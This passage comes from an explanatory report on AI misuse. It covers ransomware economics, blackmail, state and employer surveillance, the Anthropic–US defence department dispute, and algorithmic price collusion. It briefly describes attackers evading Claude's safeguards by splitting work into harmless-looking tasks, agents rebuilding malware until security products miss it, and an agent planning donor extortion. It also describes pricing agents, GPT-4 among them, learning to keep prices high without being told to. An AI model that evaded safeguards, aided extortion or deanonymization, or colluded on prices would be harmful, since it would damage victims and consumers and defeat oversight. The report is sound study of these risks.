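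How quickly organizations install an update also matters, because the update can show attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need 30 days to turn that information into a working attack and a hospital takes 40 days to install the update, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 39 days. Finding flaws faster does little for this hospital unless it can also install updates faster.

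Agents are also changing how attacks are detected. When a security product recognised a spy group's software, the group used to have to rebuild it, which took time. A Russian espionage group described by Anthropic had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools, then modify and rebuild the tools until they went undetected. But AI-written attack code can also help defenders, because it often contains comments explaining what each step is for. The code in Sysdig's case even ranked databases by their expected return. Clark suggests using such comments to detect attacks, though attackers could presumably learn to remove them.

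New software flaws don't seem to have driven extortion so far. Attacks through software flaws declined in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which draws on the cases the company handles for victims. Phishing and other deception became attackers' most common way in. A group called Silent Ransom, which extracted some of the largest payments, telephoned law firms while posing as IT support. Some of its members walked into offices and talked staff into letting them use a computer.

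Defences against stolen passwords are uneven as well. Of the organisations hit by ransomware attacks that began with a stolen password, 97% already had multi-factor authentication (a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone) in some form, according to Sophos (2026), another security company. An attacker can still get in by using the password to an account without the second check, or by persuading an employee to approve the login.

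The claim that AI helps attackers more than defenders is most convincing for small organisations and others that update their software slowly. Coveware finds that smaller firms are more likely to suffer break-ins through unpatched flaws, while large ones face more targeted deception. A big software maker with its own security staff may well gain more than its attackers, because it can use AI models to find flaws and repair them itself.

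### What victims pay

Victims can still refuse to pay a ransom, even if AI agents make attacks cheaper. Chainalysis found that ransom payments fell in 2022 and reached $1.1 billion in 2023, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The United States Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2025), also counted about $1.1 billion for 2023, across 1,512 incidents, and called it a record. It counted 1,476 incidents in 2024.

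Ransomware payments were roughly flat in 2025, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%, so gangs earned about a third less per claimed attack. Chainalysis puts the 2024 total at $892 million and the 2025 total at about $820 million, the latter according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The 2025 figure is 8% lower but less complete, because Chainalysis keeps identifying payments for months after a year ends. Its first count for 2025 was about 1% higher than its first count for 2024, which was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to rise to around $900 million.

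Several companies also track the share of victims who pay. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports on negotiations handled by the security company GuidePoint.

| Source of the figures | Period | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 2024 | 63% |
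| Chainalysis, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 2025 | 29% |
| Coveware, reported by TechRadar | July to September 2025 | 23% overall, 19% for data theft alone |
| Coveware | April to June 2026 | A new low overall, 15% for data theft alone |
| GuidePoint, reported by Hinton | July to September 2025 | 50% of 18 cases |
| GuidePoint, reported by Hinton | July to September 2026 | 21% of 29 cases |
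| Sophos | 2026 report | 48% of those whose data was encrypted |

Sophos's figure is much higher than the other recent ones, probably because it covers only victims whose files were locked. These victims have an urgent reason to pay, since a hospital, for example, may need the key to read its patient records. When a thief has only copied the files, the victim can buy only a promise to delete them, and such promises have proved unreliable. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from a software company called Klue and reportedly received a ransom to delete them, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data.

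Stealing data from many organisations through a single software flaw has been one of the most profitable kinds of extortion, but it has become less effective. In 2021 the gang CL0P used one flaw in file-transfer software to steal data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of them paid, probably earning CL0P tens of millions of dollars from an exploit that reportedly cost a few hundred thousand. If only 15% pay, a gang needs two-thirds more victims to get the same number of payments, and AI agents could help it break into that many more organisations.

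Victims who still pay often pay more. In GuidePoint's cases, the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000 in a year. But the number of clients who paid fell from nine to about six, so the total paid fell by roughly 11%, even though GuidePoint handled 61% more cases. With so few payments, one large one could reverse the result. In Coveware's cases for the second quarter of 2026, the average payment was about $1.88 million and the median only $150,000, because a few victims, notably law firms, paid very large sums.

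Gangs therefore have reason to run both cheap attacks on many victims and carefully prepared ones on a few. Attackers now study the profile pages of senior lawyers before calling them, and Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. Coveware sells help with such incidents, so it benefits when law firms are worried. The number of victims keeps growing and reached a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

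None of these totals separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. They also understate the harm, since a victim who refuses to pay still has to repair the damage. The casino company MGM paid no ransom after an attack in 2023 and estimated its losses at over $100 million. Total payments can stay flat even as attacks rise and more organisations have to rebuild their systems.

### Blackmail of individuals

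A company facing extortion can usually hire lawyers and specialist negotiators, while a private person with an embarrassing secret often has to decide alone and quickly. The agent in the August 2025 case drew up plans that included extorting people named in the stolen files. In Anthropic's reconstruction of one such plan, an organisation's major donors would be threatened with the release of what they gave. Anthropic didn't report that the criminal had carried out this part of the plan.

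Searching a large pile of stolen data for secrets used to cost more than it was worth. Suppose a gang holds 100,000 private mailboxes, one in 1,000 contains a secret, and one in ten of those owners pays the $2,000 the gang demands to keep it hidden. The gang collects $20,000. Hiring people at $10 an hour to read the mailboxes, at an hour each, would cost $1 million. Using a language model at ten cents per mailbox would cost $10,000, leaving the gang a profit of $10,000.

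Errors would cut into that profit. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the harmless mailboxes, the gang gets about 1,000 false leads along with its 100 real ones, and ten out of eleven threats go to people with nothing to hide. Some of them will call the police. The gang could pay someone to check each lead first, but at half an hour per lead, this would cost about $5,500, more than half of the remaining profit.

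One person can now build a search engine for stolen personal data. The French-speaking activist who attacked WordPress sites in 2026 also used Claude to create one. It combined tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including national health identifiers and justice system data, with files the activist had stolen from political organisations. Visitors to a set of hidden websites could then search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic describes the motive as political and mentions no demands for money. A blackmailer would need much the same tool, but would keep the results private unless the victim refused to pay.

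Sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) used to depend on a real picture, which the blackmailer often got by deceiving or pressuring the victim. Image generators can now make a convincing fake from an ordinary photograph, so the blackmailer may not need to steal any data. Anyone with a photograph online is a possible target, including people who have never sent an intimate picture. The FBI warned the public about this in June 2023, after adults and children reported that someone had turned their pictures into explicit images.

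Paying for deletion makes even less sense here than it does for a company, because someone who made a fake image can make another from the same photograph within minutes. Frightened people may pay anyway, especially if the blackmailer gives them an hour to decide and has a list of their relatives. As fakes become more familiar, victims may find it easier to convince others that a picture is false. That will help an adult whose employer is sent a fake more than it will help a teenager whose classmates share one knowing that it's fake.

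## Surveillance and coercion

Surveillance means collecting information about people in order to influence or control them. Coercion means threatening people with harm so that they do something or keep quiet. A blackmailer needs only one secret to make a demand, but a stalker, or a ruler or employer who wants lasting obedience, has to keep watching people.

Coercion through surveillance usually takes four steps. Someone collects data, links the records about each person, infers what that person thinks or plans, and acts on the inference, for example by arresting or firing them.

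### The watchers that software can replace

Surveillance used to take huge numbers of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. At the same ratio, a country of 100 million would need more than half a million full-time staff. Stasi officers opened letters, tapped phones and wrote reports, but they could closely follow only a small part of the population.

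Suppose a government wanted to read everything that 100 million citizens write and receive, at 5,000 words per person per day. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 20 minutes a day for each citizen, so the government would need about four million readers working eight-hour days. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. At ten cents per million tokens, a cheap model could read the same text for roughly $24 million a year, though it would misread many jokes, as human readers would.

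Phones, cameras and payment systems already collect much of the data needed for surveillance as people go about their lives. Arrests still require officers, who might object, but software can freeze a bank account or cancel a travel permit without them.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems used in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, drawing on audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. The most complete is in Xinjiang in western China, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to watch the Uyghur minority. It combines biometric, medical, location and phone data with electricity use and records of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras feeding it run software meant to recognise Uyghur faces.

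Simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determine whom police in Xinjiang detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable. Better models will probably matter most for analysing records that simple rules can't handle, such as years of conversations that someone held under a false name.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

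Records are easy to link when they share a phone number or a face, but harder when people post under invented names, as many dissidents, whistleblowers and abuse survivors do. A skilled investigator could often work out who they were, but it might take hours, so few people were worth the trouble.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and had the agent search the web for the person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest.

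Each search cost between $1 and $4. At that price, a government could try to identify a million accounts for a few million dollars.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate would probably be lower for people who are really hiding, because their test subjects had chosen to reveal who they were. In another experiment, they found that people who wrote more were easier to match. They split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets, one from a large general forum and the other from smaller specialist ones, and tried to match the two using only opinions about films. Allowing one wrong answer in ten, they could match 3% of people who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Regular contributors may therefore have very little protection, though people who post rarely still have some.

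AI companies can train models to refuse to identify anonymous people, but users may avoid a refusal by splitting the job into summarising, searching and ranking, which each look harmless alone. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got around its safeguards partly by splitting their work into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting such misuse, and suggest that websites limit bulk downloads of user data.

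### Rulers facing protest

Identifying protesters doesn't necessarily stop protests. The best evidence that it helps comes from a study of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

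The effect of the technology is hard to measure because police buy it where they already have trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which police can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and visibility affect whether unrest also breaks out in a given area. The researchers checked whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where police already owned more facial recognition.

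A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought surveillance cameras. Cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals, which makes it less likely that more capable governments in these areas explain the result.

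The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a standard error large enough that the true cut could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather was random, police forces didn't buy the technology at random, so some other feature of well-equipped forces could explain part of the result. Censors may also have kept some unrest out of the news, although the results were similar for protests and for less sensitive events. The study supports the conclusion that facial recognition prevents some local unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and their study can't show whether the technology would save a government facing a mass revolt.

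The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. Software seems to have replaced some of the officers who watched the public. A smaller force also has fewer officers who might refuse an order, though the study did not examine refusals.

Within two years of winning a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's spending on repression can give other governments better tools.

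Rulers sometimes introduce these systems as conveniences. Moscow's metro presented its facial recognition system, Sfera, as an easier way to pay fares. By 2022, police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, according to reports collected by Sania and colleagues. Many past protesters also said police had arrested them preemptively, shortly before major holidays.

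### Why false alarms restrain some users more than others

Arresting people before they act requires predicting what they will do, and even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning a serious crime, and a system flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The police get 990 real targets and about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one in a hundred flagged people is planning a serious crime.

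A police force bound by courts can't do much with this list. Each suspect has only a 1% chance of being guilty, which is far too low to justify an arrest. Investigating each one for ten hours would keep more than 500 officers busy for a year. People wrongly arrested could also sue.

A ruler who mainly needs people to be afraid can tolerate a list with this many false alarms. Suppose the 1,000 targets are planning a protest instead of a crime. Deterrence depends on how much joining them raises a person's risk of arrest, which here goes from 0.1% to 99%. Staying at home is much safer, even though almost everyone in prison is innocent. The false alarms may even spread the fear. If each of the 100,000 innocent prisoners has 50 friends and relatives, up to five million people will know someone the police took away.

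Mass arrests can also backfire. If 1% of those five million people turned against the ruler, the ruler would gain 50,000 new opponents, fifty times as many as before. Rulers therefore have a reason to prefer milder punishments, such as a night in a cell or a lost job.

A system can produce fewer false alarms by flagging only the people it rates as near-certain matches, but it will miss most targets. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method used this way would identify 9% of the people with a match, and nine in ten of its answers would be right.

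The data can't support that estimate. For nine in ten answers to be right, the method could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the researchers tested it on only about 5,000 such people. Even if it made no errors in those tests, its true error rate could still be one in 2,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the answers would be right.

### Police and immigration authorities in democracies

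Recognising a wanted person's face is much easier than predicting a crime, and the case for legitimate use is strongest here. London's Metropolitan Police use vans with cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, the force reported scanning more than three million faces and making 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning 100 million people would produce about 320 false alarms instead of 100,000. Officers can also check a match on the spot by asking for identification.

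The London figures don't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway, and they count only the errors that police noticed. Still, they suggest that false alarms are manageable when police are looking for particular people. Tools for linking accounts could also help police find scammers and blackmailers who hide behind false names.

A facial recognition van that can find a violent offender can also find a protester, so much depends on who is on the watchlist. Thirteen British police forces used such vans when Sania and colleagues made their comparison. Britain had no specific law on facial recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations, and outside auditors found that operators had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate.

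American police rely heavily on cameras that read licence plates. The company Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and the customers who own the data include police, businesses and neighbourhood associations. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigations found many entries too vague for auditors to use. Some federal agencies have got around state limits on this data through informal sharing arrangements. Sania and colleagues point out that a scattered network like this can be harder to control than a central one, because nobody is clearly responsible for it and no single decision can shut it down.

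US immigration authorities are linking several steps of the chain. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired the data company Palantir for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track each case. Officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that tries to identify people from a photograph of their face.

In July 2025 ICE gained access to personal details of about 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients gave their addresses to get medical care, and if some of them now avoid doctors, the harm will reach people ICE never looks for. Supporters can argue that enforcing immigration law is legitimate and that the government already held the data.

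### Employers, data sellers and stalkers

Employers need much less investigation to trace activity to a person, because their staff log in under their own names on equipment the company controls. They can also punish staff without going to court. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business for monitoring workers too closely through their handheld scanners. The system recorded when a worker was idle for ten minutes or more, or scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.

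Scanners are suited to monitoring work that a company can count. Language models could extend this monitoring to office work by reading messages and summarising calls. A company could use one to look for staff who seem likely to leave or organise a union, then quietly pass them over for promotion. An employee flagged by mistake might never learn that this was why they weren't promoted. Workers can leave such a company, but that helps less if other employers buy the same software.

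Data sellers collect and link records, and their customers decide how to use them. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about them without proper consent. Insurers could use the driving data to set their rates. Retailers can use similar records to personalise prices, and a government agency can buy them without running its own cameras.

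A stalker usually cares about one person, so easy access to the tools matters more than the low cost of watching millions. Some stalkers already have access. A police chief in Kansas used Flock cameras 164 times over about four months to track his former girlfriend. Sania and colleagues report that Flock can't detect this kind of abuse by its users.

Language models can supply some of the skill needed for surveillance to people without a police login. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could find a known person's anonymous account, a task close to a stalker's. They used the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts from which they had removed direct identifiers. Their method found 45% of the people, with 99% of its answers correct. An older technique, adapted from one for matching film ratings, found 0.1%.

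Someone who has left a violent partner might write anonymously about a new town or job. The former partner could check each possible match against private knowledge of the victim, so false matches offer the victim little protection. A false match may also lead the former partner to a stranger's home.

### What legal limits have achieved

Legal and official checks seem to work best when they take effect before a system spreads. Amsterdam built a program called SlimmeCheck to flag welfare applications for fraud investigations. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities, and the city dropped it after a series of bias audits. It was the only one of the six systems in Sania and colleagues' comparison that officials had formally shut down.

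A ban can rule out a use of AI without anyone having to prove harm in each case. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and it restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for some serious crimes.

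Other limits are easier to get around. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a phone company, but federal agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without one. In the Medicaid dispute, a federal judge temporarily stopped ICE from using data on people in 20 states, then in December 2025 allowed it to use basic details such as addresses. The states that sued kept medical records out of the arrangement, but agents may need only an address to make an arrest.

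Requiring a person to approve each decision can also be a weak safeguard. The Israeli military said that analysts checked the targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system it used in Gaza. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, some analysts spent only 20 seconds on each, checking whether the target was male.

Rulers can exempt themselves from limits on surveillance. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement from its limits. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a lone protester whom police had identified with facial recognition and arrested in the Moscow metro. By then Russia had left the European human rights convention, so the ruling had little practical force there.

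### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

AI companies can also limit surveillance through their contracts. The Trump administration challenged one such limit in 2026, in a dispute described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or directly see how the defence department used its models.

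In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, lawfully buy location records and then use AI to build a profile of almost everyone, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance. Two American civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported Anthropic in court and warned about applying AI to the large amounts of data that the department and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

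Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the government's main argument when he wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a president but not a company's management. But the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

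The administration did much more than switch suppliers. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to sabotage or spying, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 law. That designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon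 supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. It found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not the company's political views.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

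Both cases are about how the government treated Anthropic, so a final win for either side would not settle whether agencies may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. One company's refusal also does little to prevent such surveillance if its competitors will do the work. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised them.

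## Price-fixing, personalised pricing and market manipulation

Companies can use AI to make customers pay more without threatening or deceiving anyone. Pricing programs can keep prices above what competition would produce, or estimate how much each customer would pay. Trading programs can take money from other investors in similar ways. Some of these practices are legal. Most victims lose only a few dollars at a time, but there can be millions of them.

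A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, so members usually meet, check on each other and threaten anyone who cheats. Prosecutors can later use emails and witnesses from those meetings to convict them. In algorithmic collusion, pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level, whether or not their owners agreed to do so. If the owners made no agreement, investigators have no accomplice who could confess to one.

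Misuse of AI, in the sense used here, is deliberate, so it doesn't include a shopkeeper who hasn't noticed that their software does this, but it does include one who notices the effect and keeps the software because of it.

### How programs keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns $17,000 a week while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns $25,000 that week. But if the other station then cuts its price too, and both earn only $10,000 a week for three weeks before prices recover, the first station makes $55,000 over the four weeks instead of $68,000. A pricing program that tries undercutting often enough can learn that it doesn't pay, without the owners ever speaking to each other.

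Economists measure the result with a profit-gain index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when it picks the price that earns it the most in the current period, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if one owner set both prices. If these are $10,000 and $20,000 for the petrol stations, the index is (17 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.7. An index of 0 means normal competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

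The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for every price in every situation, and after each round it updates the score of the price it has just tried:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

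Here α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually settles on those with the highest scores. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each firm had charged, so its table held 3,375 scores, one for each price in each of 225 situations.

The average index was 0.85 across 1,000 sessions with two firms. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors helped customers but didn't restore competition. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

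To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price ended up worse off. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave much less weight to future profits, the index fell to 0.16. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude by punishing price cuts.

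The programs learned very slowly. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds before their behaviour stabilised, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise calls learning in a live market impractical, and instead trains its programs beforehand by having them play against each other.

### Do the programs really punish price cuts?

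*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), a replication, also found high prices but disputes the explanation for them. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, and prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then switched off learning and examined how the programs behaved.

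A forced price cut again led the rival to cut its price, and then both prices recovered. But in 94% of pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. It seems odd to punish a competitor for raising its price, so these cuts may just be how the pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable way to depart from the usual prices. A single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best departure raised profits by an average of 17.5%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the departures that would raise their profits.

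This is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which about half the pairs could not profit by departing from their usual prices and the rest could have gained very little by doing so. The two teams trained their programs somewhat differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the explanation affects how well the scheme would work outside the laboratory. When the researchers paired each program with one from another training run, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If a firm trained its program in private and then released it into a market, the program might therefore hardly collude at all. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the programs kept learning. Profits collapsed at first, then partly recovered after tens of thousands more rounds.

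*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table in simpler methods, reached cooperative prices in some runs. This result doesn't show whether trial and error in a simulation resembles the way firms' pricing software learns.

### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

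The researchers tested two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and total profits were close to a monopoly's. Even the second version produced an index of about 0.55.

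The models' notes help explain why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

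In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average index was about 0.43, well above zero but lower than GPT-4's, so collusion doesn't always increase as models improve.

When the two firms used different versions of the instructions, the firm with the more competitive version earned more. A firm therefore has a reason to switch to more aggressive software, which could break up the collusion, unless its competitor notices and responds. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market was much simpler than a real one. Real products have many sellers, changing costs and customers who can wait for a sale.

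### German petrol stations

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways typical of such software. It found that most of these changes happened around 2017.

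Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because business is improving, which would make the software appear to have raised profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

In an earlier working-paper version by Assad and the same co-authors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it but didn't change when only one did. Better forecasting or lower costs don't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped a station that had no competitors or adopted alone.

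These percentages apply to the station's margin, not the price at the pump. If the margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase adds a little over 2 cents a litre, or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice. The study infers adoption from prices, without access to the software, so it can't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or were designed to follow competitors' price increases.

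### RealPage and American rents

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Its programs have more than 80% of the market for such software, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a presentation by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026). Unlike the programs in the experiments, RealPage's software connected competing landlords directly.

Landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, including the rents tenants actually paid. RealPage's software used this data to recommend a price for each available flat every day. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that some features also limited rent decreases and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information. Landlords could reject the recommendations, but a landlord who expects competitors to receive similar advice has less reason to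 fear losing tenants by raising the rent.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that rent-setting software cost tenants in buildings using it an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the estimate compares the rents that would maximise landlords' combined profits with those that would maximise each landlord's own. The method assumes that landlords using the same software set rents jointly, so it can't prove that they did. RealPage, which sells such software, complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

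Calder-Wang and Kim tested that assumption using rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. A model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit fitted the data better than the alternatives. They estimated that this added $25 a month to the rent on each of 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year. They also found that landlords using the software lowered rents faster in downturns and raised them faster in recoveries, so some tenants benefited at times.

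One reason for the smaller figure may be that apartment buildings are usually almost full. If a landlord raises the rent, a competitor with two empty flats can take only two of the tenants who leave. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published by PYMNTS that competition is already weak when buildings are this full, so landlords gain less by coordinating.

Shared data can also raise rents without collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong may independently decide to charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are trying to separate this effect from that of collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), which is still a preliminary draft.

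In November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with RealPage. Its main terms would:

- stop the software from using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent
- allow training on such data only when it is at least 12 months old
- bar models of local effects for any area smaller than a state
- require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
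- put a court-appointed monitor in place

RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called the deal a sham because it still lets the software use public data. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," Hepner told Common Dreams. Public listings show advertised rents but often leave out discounts and the final agreed rents, so the restriction should make coordination less precise. The government's case against landlords continued separately. Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager, later settled too, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

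Tenants brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Angeion Group, the settlement's administrator, lists about 40 landlords and property managers among the settling companies (*In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices.

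The settlement covers just over seven years of rent. If the White House estimate is right, $360 million is about five weeks of overcharges. On Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, it is about 15 weeks. Settlements are usually smaller than the alleged harm because both sides might lose at trial, and the landlords also had legal costs. Still, a landlord who expected to pay back only a few months of gains from a seven-year scheme would have little financial reason to avoid it.

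### Charging each customer a different price

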